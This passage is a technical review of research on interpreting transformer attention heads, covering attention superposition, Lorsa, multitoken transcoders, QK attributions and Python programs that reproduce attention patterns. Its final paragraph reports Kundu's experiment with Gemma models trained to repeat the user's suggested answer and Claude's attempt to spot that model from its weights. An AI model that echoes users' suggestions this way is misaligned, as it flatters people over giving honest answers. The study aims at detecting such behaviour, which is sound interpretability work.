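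An invented example shows how two heads can handle three phrases. Suppose full attention to "keep" in head 1 adds 3 to the logit of "mind", −3 to "bay" and 2 to "wraps", while in head 2 it adds −3, 3 and 2. Any attention not on "keep" goes to a sink.

| Context | Head 1's weight on "keep" | Head 2's weight on "keep" | "mind" | "bay" | "wraps" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep … in | 0.8 | 0 | 2.4 | −2.4 | 1.6 |
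| keep … at | 0 | 0.8 | −2.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| keep … under | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

The correct word always scores highest in the layer's output. But after "keep … under", head 1 by itself adds 1.5 to "mind" and only 1.0 to "wraps". A list of rules for head 1 would rank "keep … under mind" above "keep … under wraps", and a list for head 2 would rank "bay" above "wraps". Both lists would describe their heads correctly, but the heads' errors cancel in the layer's output. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan therefore warned against studying one head in isolation.

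Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) corrected the interpretation, showing that two heads can implement a large number of OV-incoherent skip-trigrams without error. In the example, the first head attends to the current token, "in", and raises the logit of "mind", which would complete the phrase. The second head attends to "keep" if it is present and writes nothing. If "keep" is absent, the second head attends to the current token and subtracts what the first head added. "Mind" therefore becomes more likely after "in" only when "keep" occurred earlier.

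This is the competition for attention that Shlegeris described. "Keep" has no effect on any logit in either head, so a search that starts from high value scores would never select it as a key. Friedman and colleagues' test for distractors would miss it too, because it requires a negative value score. The trained models used a less tidy version, in which each head handled a subset of the skip-trigrams. The Anthropic researchers were no longer sure that "attention head superposition" was the best name for what they had found. A commenter on *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* speculated that the researchers had gone wrong by still thinking of one-layer models as sets of skip-trigrams.

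In January 2024, Anthropic published a toy model that looked more like superposition in neurons. The researchers generated five "true" attention behaviours, each with its own attention pattern and OV weights, and trained a model to represent them with two heads. The five behaviours formed a regular geometric pattern, but generally only if most of the OV weights were zero. Because the model received the five attention patterns as inputs and mixed them, the experiment doesn't show whether the queries and keys of a real head could produce such mixtures.

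GPT-2 shows some evidence of the same spreading. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a connection between features that was carried by more than forty heads. After further training that favoured sparse attention, five heads were enough. Across ten attribution graphs, it took on average 3.4 times as many heads to account for 90% of the attribution in the original model as in the sparse one. This suggests a behaviour may span many heads even when the task doesn't require it.

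### Replacing a layer with thousands of simpler heads

If several heads share a skip-trigram, one remedy is to train a new attention layer that gives it its own head. *Progress on Attention*, a 2025 update by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, reports that they tried this first. Anthropic's interpretability team had made attention superposition a priority the year before, and the update covers what they had tried since then. They asked readers to treat it like preliminary experiments that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

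Their replacement layer has many heads and learns to reproduce the original layer's output from the same input. A penalty keeps each head simple:

penalty = (‖W_QK‖ · ‖W_OV‖)^β, with ½ < β < 1

Here W_QK and W_OV are a head's combined query-key and value-output matrices. The norm is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measures the matrix's total strength across its independent directions.

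The range of β matters because the penalty should separate unrelated skip-trigrams but keep an induction head whole. Suppose one head contains two unrelated skip-trigrams, each with a strength of 1 in both matrices. Its penalty is (2 × 2)^β, or 2.83 for β = 0.75. Splitting them into two heads, each with a penalty of 1, lowers the total to 2. An induction head with two matching directions and two copying directions also has a penalty of 2.83, but splitting it raises the total. Every match must work with every copy, so a split into rank-one heads would take four of them, with a total penalty of 4. A split into two heads would total 3.36.

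In practice, the layer contained heads for specific skip-trigrams and others that seemed to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. Jermyn and colleagues thought poor optimisation was the most likely reason. They struggled to scale the layer efficiently to large numbers of heads, and they had many possible loss functions but no clear metric for choosing among them. They still thought the approach could probably work, though not easily. *Gated Attention Blocks* describes a related method that gave each skip-trigram a single head, but in models trained on the 2023 toy task.

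*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) got a similar layer to work in full language models by simplifying only the OV side. Its method, low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), replaces each attention layer with thousands of heads that each write a single direction. A head's activation is one number, the attention-weighted sum of one value per source token. At each position, only the heads with the largest activations contribute to the output.

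| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate sets of query and key weights | 96 | 256 |
| Parameters per layer, original | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters per layer, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

Lorsa's heads aren't independent, because groups of 64 in Pythia and 128 in Llama share the same query and key weights. He et al. tried giving queries and keys fewer dimensions than in the original heads, but the approximation became much worse. They acknowledge that each group is almost the same as an ordinary head, except that only some of its output directions are active at a time. Lorsa therefore separates what a head writes much more thoroughly than where it attends.

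One Lorsa head in Pythia performs induction for the word "you". It attends to "you" when the word before it matches the current token, for example "thank". Two original heads in the sixth layer contribute almost equally to it, and both perform induction more generally. In Llama, He and colleagues found three Lorsa heads that pick up the first number in "36+62=". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number to which all three respond.

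To see how often a Lorsa head spans several original heads, He and colleagues counted how many original heads were needed to supply 90% of its output. In Pythia, about half of the Lorsa heads needed only one, roughly a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three, and another eighth needed more. In the paper's main text, they instead report that about 25% span several heads, and they don't explain the difference.

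Another of their experiments supports treating the original heads as units, at least for attention patterns. They fixed Lorsa's query and key weights to those of the original model and trained only the rest. Lorsa then failed to reproduce 12.4% of the variance, compared with 11.3% when it learned all weights from scratch, so learning new attention patterns helped only slightly.

Lorsa heads were about as interpretable as SAE features in an automated test adapted from Bills and colleagues' method. In 24 layer-by-layer comparisons, Lorsa scored significantly higher in six and lower in three. But most Lorsa heads never became active, and He and colleagues' early attempts to find Lorsa heads that work together across layers failed. The 2026 conference version adds induction heads that match characters rather than tokens, and a toy transformer whose Lorsa version shows clean circuits.

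### Features that choose their own mix of heads

After the replacement layer stalled, Jermyn and colleagues turned to a model that reuses the original attention patterns. A multitoken transcoder calculates feature activations at each source token, much as an SAE does, and then moves each feature with its own mixture of heads. For feature k, the activation that arrives at position i is

zₖ(i) = Σⱼ (Σₕ cₖₕ aʰᵢⱼ) fₖ(xⱼ)

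where fₖ(xⱼ) is its activation at source j and aʰᵢⱼ is head h's attention weight. The numbers cₖₕ, which can be negative, are the feature's head loadings. A decoder then turns the features that arrive into an approximation of the layer's output.

Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer transformer. Many features had readable patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a list of 1s. Others performed induction, relying mainly on known induction heads.

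To test for attention superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained a second version in which each feature could use only one head. It usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features also looked worse, and attended much more often between tokens that seemed unrelated. They called this a "moderate update" towards attention superposition. Some loss is unsurprising, since a restricted model has fewer ways to fit the data. Mixing heads can also help by subtracting one head's pattern from another's, even if the two heads don't share a behaviour. But a factor of two to four is large, and suggests that lists of rules for separate heads will often be longer than necessary.

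The same experiments give some support to the form of a skip-gram rule, which links where a head attends to what it passes on. The researchers trained features as in an ordinary SAE, without regard to attention, and then moved each through a single head. The resulting features were harder to interpret than those of a single-head transcoder. They also performed about as well or substantially worse, except when few features were active and the error was high. Jermyn and colleagues concluded that where a head attends and what it passes on are probably coupled, and that researchers should study them jointly.

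They found no sign, though, that skip-trigrams form a separate category. A skip-trigram has to move only one direction, while a general induction head has to copy many. In a multitoken transcoder, a behaviour that moves many directions should appear as a cluster of features with similar head loadings. If the two kinds were distinct, there should be many small clusters and a few large ones. Instead, cluster sizes followed a smooth power law, even when the researchers varied the number of clusters over several orders of magnitude. If cluster size is a fair measure of how much a behaviour moves, skip-trigrams sit at one end of a continuum, and many behaviours near them would need several linked rules.

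Some of this structure extends across layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained SAEs on the value vectors of the fourth and tenth layers, which contained the clearest induction heads. One SAE for both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs with the same error, which they considered significant evidence of shared representations. It is weaker evidence that heads in the two layers jointly carry out one behaviour, because information in the residual stream can persist from the fourth layer to the tenth. The value vectors may therefore share features even if the heads use them for different purposes.

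### Why a head attends where it does

Multitoken transcoders take the attention weights from the original model, so they can't explain why a head attends where it does. Jermyn and colleagues consider this the core remaining problem. In a multiple-choice question, for example, all the interesting logic is in choosing which answer to attend to. A feature that moves "B" to the end of the prompt doesn't explain why the head attended to B.

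Their proposed method, QK diagonalization, learns one set of features for a head's queries and another for its keys. In the sum over pairs of SAE features, every query feature can interact with every key feature. Here each query feature has a single partner:

ŝᵢⱼ = Σₙ uₙ(qᵢ) · vₙ(kⱼ)

Here uₙ(qᵢ) is the activation of query feature n at the destination, and vₙ(kⱼ) is the activation of its partner at the source. With 1,000 features on each side, there are 1,000 terms instead of a million. Training applies the softmax to the estimated scores and compares the result with the head's real attention pattern. This accounts for competition between tokens, which ranking feature pairs by score does not.

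Each pair resembles the attention half of a skip-gram rule, but early results were discouraging for short lists of such pairs. The researchers struggled to match the attention patterns while keeping the number of active features well below the head's dimension. In almost every variant, around a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the attention that was reproduced, and adding more features didn't reduce the error. Some of these induction features were more abstract than token matching, such as induction on surnames or on words for directions.

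Jermyn et al. suspected that a reasonable number of such simple pairs might not be enough to reproduce attention patterns, although they couldn't rule out a problem with training. They then turned to features in which each side is a vector instead of a single number. He et al. couldn't reduce the dimension of Lorsa's queries and keys, which also suggests that simple pairs may not be enough. In 2026, the abstract of *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* still described the field as lacking tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token.

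### One prompt or every prompt

Kamath and colleagues explained one prompt at a time, which avoided the search for a small universal set of feature pairs. Their QK attributions rank feature pairs by how much each contributes to the attention score in that prompt. The researchers also calculated how much each head contributes to each connection between features, so the explanation can include as many heads as necessary.

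The method made progress on the multiple-choice problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "B" when asked in what year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The relevant heads attended to tokens with "correct answer" features, more strongly when the prompt called for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues supported this account by suppressing those features at option B and adding them at another option. The SAEs' errors partly obscured how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

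A QK attribution has the same ingredients as the rules of Friedman and colleagues, but it breaks down the score a head produced on one prompt into terms, including those for biases and errors, that add up to that score. A skip-gram rule instead predicts what will happen whenever its two features are present. An attribution can therefore be correct for its prompt even if another feature would reverse the outcome elsewhere.

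One of Kamath and colleagues' prompts mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends in "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". The attention score came mainly from two matches, one between "Mary" at the destination and "token after 'Mary'" at the source, and the other between "name of an aunt or uncle" and itself. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", contributed little. A list of skip-gram rules would treat the two matches as separate rules and predict an activation if either applied, whereas the head adds their contributions together.

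In the earlier "Aunt Sally" example, the researchers had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. They suspect that when some heads stop attending to a token, others in later layers take over. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions to get the same effect. A rule could correctly describe any one of these heads and still explain little of the model's answer.

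Other results favour single heads. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found "concordance heads" that attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and "discordance heads" that do so when they don't match. Amplifying the output of just one such head flipped the answer. The same heads also distinguished 18+5=23 from 18+6=23, so their function isn't limited to fruit and colours.

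This function was also partly visible in the weights. The eigenvalues of the combined query-key matrix were mostly positive for concordance heads and mostly negative for discordance heads. Roughly, a concordance head attends to tokens that resemble the current one in the relevant respects. That is a general rule about a single head, but expressing it as skip-grams would require a separate entry for every matching pair, such as "banana … yellow" and "5 … 23".

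By 2026, researchers had combined attributions of this kind with Lorsa. In February, *Llamascopium*, the software library of He and colleagues' group, OpenMOSS, introduced "complete replacement models". These use Lorsa for attention and transcoders for MLPs, so both kinds of layer consist of sparse units. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a public tool that draws graphs of these attributions for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. For each Lorsa unit, the tool lists the query and key features that contributed most to the unit's attention. Each graph is still specific to one prompt.

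### The case for a network's own units

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, challenged the idea that researchers need replacement units. In *Neural Networks are Already Clean*, he argued that the field had misread the evidence for superposition and that a network's own mechanisms are its "legible building blocks". The newsletter thezvi quotes his main figures, from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. About 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron) had one main role, another 7% had two related roles, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

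According to Cammarata, neurons come to respond to apparently unrelated inputs because they generalise step by step. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter, thinks the work is an important advance but that some reactions overstated it. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) offers related evidence that many features in transcoders are "neurons in disguise".

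The audit figures cover only neurons, not attention heads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still describes heads and whole MLP blocks as mostly not immediately understandable. Cammarata's general argument could extend to heads, because the softmax acts on each head separately, as the nonlinear function does on each neuron, and so makes the head a natural unit. But a neuron outputs one number, while a head in GPT-2 small outputs 64, so a head could attend to a token for one consistent reason and still pass on many different things. In Pythia, the Lorsa units that come mainly from a single head far outnumber the layer's twelve heads, though this is partly because He and colleagues allowed each unit to write only one direction.

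## 2026: Programs written to reproduce attention patterns

A skip-gram rule is a simple program that checks whether one feature occurred earlier and another is active now. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, used arbitrary Python functions instead. A language model writes a function that takes a text and returns a head's attention weights, and the researchers test whether the function can replace those weights inside the transformer. The functions describe only where a head attends, while the head's value and output matrices still determine what it passes on.

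### From attention maps to Python functions

Hayes and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B, Llama-3B and BERT-base, an older model whose heads can also attend to later tokens. They did the following for each head:

1. They ran the model on TinyStories and recorded the head's attention matrix, which has a row for each destination token and a column for each source token.
2. They kept the largest 2.5% of the weights and summarised them as token pairs in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens.
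3. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, wrote a Python function to reproduce the matrix. The function could use software libraries that label parts of speech and grammatical relations.
4. They compared the function's weights with the real ones, using the Jensen–Shannon distance between probability distributions. Claude then saw the texts on which the function did best and worst, and revised it once.
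5. They kept whichever version did better on held-out texts.

The published example prompt is for the second head in GPT-2's first layer. In a sentence that begins "He followed me everywhere!", "everywhere" attends to itself with a weight of 1.000 and "followed" attends to itself with a weight of 0.998. A function that makes every token attend to itself would closely match this head's pattern.

The library cost about $150 and came from fewer than 4,000 candidates. It contains fewer than 1,000 programs according to the paper's abstract, but 1,664 according to its method section, one for each head in the four models. The smaller number may include only programs that were the best match for some head.

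### Measuring the overlap

To evaluate the finished programs, Hayes and colleagues used intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = Σᵢⱼ min(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ) / Σᵢⱼ max(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ)

Here A is the real attention matrix and Â is the program's. The score is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they never put weight on the same source. The table applies the score to "Madrid mostly speaks" and a program that always attends to the first token. The weights for "speaks" are from the first section, and those for "mostly" are invented.

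| Destination | Real weights | Program's weights | Sum of minima | Sum of maxima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| mostly | 0.7, 0.3 | 1, 0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| speaks | 0.665, 0.090, 0.245 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.665 | 1.335 |
| Total | | | 2.365 | 3.635 |

The IoU is 2.365 / 3.635, or 0.65. Since every row sums to one, the score depends only on p, the share of attention that the program puts in the right place: IoU = p / (2 − p). In the example, p is 0.79. An IoU of 0.69 corresponds to a p of 0.82.

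IoU counts every destination token equally, which can hide a head's function. Suppose a head attends to the first token at 95 of 100 positions and does something useful at the other five. A program that always chooses the first token gets an IoU of 0.90, although it is wrong at all five useful positions.

### Most heads' best programs were written for other heads

The programs often did poorly on the heads Claude had written them for, so Hayes and colleagues also searched all the programs written for a model's heads and picked the best one for each head. The main text and the appendix give different averages for these best programs.

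| | GPT-2 small | TinyLlama-1.1B | Llama-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of heads | 144 | 704 | 672 |
| Mean IoU, program written for the head | 0.46 | 0.28 | – |
| Mean IoU, best program (appendix) | 0.61 | 0.67 | – |
| Mean IoU, best program (main text) | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Heads whose best program was written for another head | 95.8% | 99.9% | – |

In all four models, the best programs clearly beat random and uniform attention. BERT's heads were the hardest to match, and Hayes and colleagues attribute this to BERT's use of context from both directions.

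They suggest that the scores rise with model size because heads in larger models are more specialised. The comparison between GPT-2 and TinyLlama doesn't support this well. The programs written for a particular head did much worse in TinyLlama than in GPT-2. Only the best programs did better, and TinyLlama had 704 programs to choose from while GPT-2 had 144. The best of a larger set will usually fit better even if the heads are no simpler. But library size can't explain the further rise in Llama-3B, whose library is slightly smaller than TinyLlama's.

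The low scores for the original programs also mean that Claude usually failed to work out what a particular head was doing. The good matches mostly come from trying many general programs on every head. A program found this way can still describe a head correctly, but it is weaker evidence of whether a language model can explain an unfamiliar head from examples.

### Replacing heads with programs

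A prediction score doesn't measure whether a description's errors affect the model's output. A program with an IoU of 0.8 might miss only attention that has no effect, or it might miss the one connection that the next-token prediction depends on. Hayes and colleagues tested whether the errors had an effect by replacing a head's attention weights with the program's while the model ran. Friedman and colleagues' rule lists don't allow this test, because they predict whether a feature is active, not how much attention each token gets.

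Hayes and colleagues replaced the heads with the highest IoU first. In the best case, replacing 25% of heads raised perplexity on TinyStories by 16%, so the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell by about 14%. Perplexity rose less when IoU was higher, with a rank correlation below −0.9 across pairs of heads and programs in every model.

The researchers had also used TinyStories to write the programs, so they ran the edited models on six multiple-choice benchmarks as well. They report that replacing up to 30–40% of heads didn't significantly reduce accuracy. But each benchmark had only 200 questions, so the margin of error for a single accuracy near 50% is about 7 percentage points, and a drop of a few points could easily go unnoticed.

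Two controls show that the choice of attention pattern matters. Replacing 5% of heads with a simple positional pattern instead of the programs raised TinyLlama's perplexity by more than 1,000%. For the second control, the researchers had Claude sort the programs into six categories, then gave each replaced head a random program from outside its best match's category. The table shows the average accuracy over three random draws with 25% of heads replaced. SciQ consists of science questions with four options, and PIQA asks which of two solutions to an everyday physical problem is better.

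| Model | SciQ (guessing: 25%) | PIQA (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 38.5% | 56.3% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 25.5% | 48.0% |
| Llama-3B | 32.3% | 48.3% |

TinyLlama did no better than guessing on either benchmark. The categories failed the researchers' own check for distinctness in all three models, so some "wrong" programs may have resembled the right ones. Any such resemblance should make the control less damaging.

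### Heads that are easy to match and easy to remove

Neither control shows that the right program does anything useful. A substantial fraction of GPT-2's heads are best matched by programs that attend mainly to the first token, the usual attention sink. These heads pass on very little because the sink's value vector tends to be small. Either a one-line program or deleting the head can reproduce that small output.

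A wrong program could do a lot of damage even if the model doesn't need the head. If the program moves the head's attention from the sink to ordinary words, which have much larger value vectors, the head adds a large and probably unhelpful vector to the residual stream.

Zero ablation, which sets a head's output to zero, separates these possibilities. If zero ablation does as little harm as the program, the replacement shows only that the model can do without the head on these texts. If it does much more harm, the program has preserved something the model uses. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that many high-scoring programs aren't very complex. They also say that the slight improvements on some benchmarks after a few replacements may resemble the effect of pruning, the removal of parts a model doesn't need. They tried to explain all heads, including unnecessary ones, because such heads may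 still reveal how a model will generalise.

It is hard to tell from attention alone which heads are unnecessary. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) defines inactive heads as those whose outputs one can set to zero, and finds that different scoring methods identify different sets of heads. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that many heads that specialise in sinks may be expendable even though the model needs the first token. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) gives a counterexample from models that process several kinds of input, where removing heads with similarly strong sinks had opposite effects on performance.

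How well a program appears to describe a head also depends on the choice of text. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in Llama 2-7B that is dormant on Wikipedia text but active on GitHub text, where setting its output to zero clearly increases prediction error. A program based only on children's stories could describe a head like this as "attend to the first token" and pass a replacement test on stories without reproducing what the head does on code.

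### Why early layers did best in one study and worst in the other

Friedman and colleagues' skip-gram rules had their highest F1 scores in GPT-2's early layers. Hayes and colleagues found that the early layers of the same model were generally harder to approximate than later ones. The two studies measured different things, so these results may not conflict.

A list of skip-gram rules only has to predict whether one output feature is active at a selected position. Suppose "then" gives "If" 40% of its attention in one text and 70% in another, and either amount is enough to activate the feature. The rule "If … then" predicts the feature correctly in both texts. A program that puts all the attention on "If" gets an IoU of 0.25 for that row in the first text and 0.54 in the second.

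Late heads can have the opposite problem. A head that attends to the first token from almost every position is easy to match with a program. But its output features may depend on what it does at the few remaining positions, which is the behavior that rules have to describe.

Sinks could therefore explain part of the difference, since they are weaker in early layers. Ran-Milo and colleagues found this in GPT-2, and *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* (2024) reports that the first two layers spread attention more evenly, while sinks often appear in intermediate layers. A simple program would then raise its score less by predicting attention to sinks in an early layer.

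This explanation has two problems. First, Hayes and colleagues say that first-token programs dominate the early layers. That could happen if the other programs fit even worse there, but one wouldn't expect it if weak sinks were the full explanation. Second, sinks alone probably can't produce the high scores in later layers. Ran-Milo and colleagues measured an average first-token weight of 0.563 in GPT-2's fourth to eleventh layers. At that average, a program that always chose the first token would have a mean IoU between 0.39 and 0.56, depending on how much the heads differ. This is lower than either of the averages for GPT-2's best programs, although the first-token weight could be higher on TinyStories.

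The form of the explanations may also matter. A first-layer head's scores come largely from a table of token pairs, which a list of rules can include one by one. A short Python function can't reproduce thousands of pairs unless they follow a pattern, and Claude sees only a few in its prompt. In later layers, the rules depend on SAE features, and Friedman and colleagues suggest the limitations of these features as a reason for the rules' lower scores. The programs avoid this source of error because they take plain text as input.

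These explanations are conjectures that neither paper tests. To test whether sinks are responsible, one could remove the first token's column from the real and predicted matrices, rescale each row to sum to one, and recalculate the IoU by layer. If they are, the advantage of later layers should shrink. The pattern may not be general, since poorly matched heads in Llama-3B occur throughout the model rather than mainly in early layers.

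### Weights and values against behaviour and code

Friedman and colleagues can derive a list of rules from weights without using any text, whereas a program summarises behaviour on particular texts. Olah drew a similar distinction in 2023 between "global" and "on distribution" explanations.

A program can match a head's behaviour without resembling its mechanism. If a program that parses the sentence's grammar matched a first-layer head in GPT-2, the match would only be a correlation, because the head has no access to a parse. Replacing the head's attention weights with the program's can't reveal this difference in mechanism as long as the two sets of weights are similar.

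Code is much more flexible than a list of skip-gram rules. A short loop can implement induction by finding an earlier copy of the current token and attending to the token after it, while a list needs a separate rule for every pair of tokens. Code can also count words and measure distances. Since the attention weights in each row must sum to one, a program also has to compute how the tokens share attention, which a list leaves out. But a reader has to understand the whole function, whereas they can check each rule in a list separately.

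The programs leave out what the head passes on, which skip-gram rules describe with value scores. One could combine the two by using a program's attention weights in Friedman and colleagues' formula for an output feature. If a program gave "Madrid" a weight of 0.7 in "Madrid mostly speaks", then with the effect of 4 from the earlier example, the predicted contribution would be 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, compared with the actual 2.66. Unlike a yes-or-no rule, the combined method would predict how strongly the feature activates and account for competition between tokens.

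Researchers were describing transformers as programs before this work. In 2023, Friedman, Wettig and Chen, three of the four people who wrote the skip-gram study, published *Learning Transformer Programs*. Hayes and colleagues describe its method as training modified transformers that can be automatically converted into discrete, readable programs. Other researchers have done the reverse, compiling human-written programs into transformer weights. Both approaches formally describe the model's computation, but neither can explain a model like GPT-2 that has already been trained in the usual way.

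### Reading a head's role from weights alone

A language model can also explain heads without seeing any attention patterns. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, November 2026) tested this as part of a replication of a study in which Takehi and colleagues gave network weights to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Kundu used Claude Opus 5.5 and three small character-level transformers, trained on Python code, English, and Japanese in Latin letters. Each had four layers with six heads. He removed the embeddings and unembeddings, so nothing indicated which character was which. Claude could do calculations on the remaining 7.1 million weights but couldn't run any part of the model.

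Kundu identified the induction heads independently by running the full models on repeated random characters. Each model had one head above his threshold, and Claude named it in all 15 runs. For the Japanese model, Claude named only that head every time. For the Python model, it always named four of the six heads in the last layer, so including the right one is less impressive, though these four had the highest measured scores. The average F1 was 0.70 for induction heads and 0.78 for previous-token heads. Claude never found the Python model's strongest previous-token head, which was in the third layer, because it assumed that such heads must be in the first layer.

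In every run, Claude multiplied out the QK and OV matrices and looked for K-composition between heads. Elhage and colleagues introduced this method in 2021, and Claude used it without being prompted to. But Claude couldn't tell what text the models had learned from, and answered "English" all 15 times.

These results are some evidence that weights can reveal a head's general role in a small model. They provide little evidence about skip-gram rules, because Claude couldn't have named any tokens without embeddings, and Kundu didn't ask it to predict attention weights or output features.

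Kundu also compared weights with observed attention directly. He trained three pairs of Gemma 3 270M models. In each pair, one model answered questions honestly and the other repeated the user's suggested answer. This time Claude had the embeddings and the vocabulary. From the weights alone, it identified the model that repeated suggestions in six out of six runs, mainly because some late heads had OV matrices that strongly copied answer labels such as "A" and "B". But the heads it named failed Kundu's test of whether they attended much more to the suggestion in that model. When Claude could also see attention patterns on texts it had written, it named different heads, which passed the test in all six runs. Kundu didn't remove the first set of heads to see whether their copying mattered, so they may still have contributed to the behaviour.
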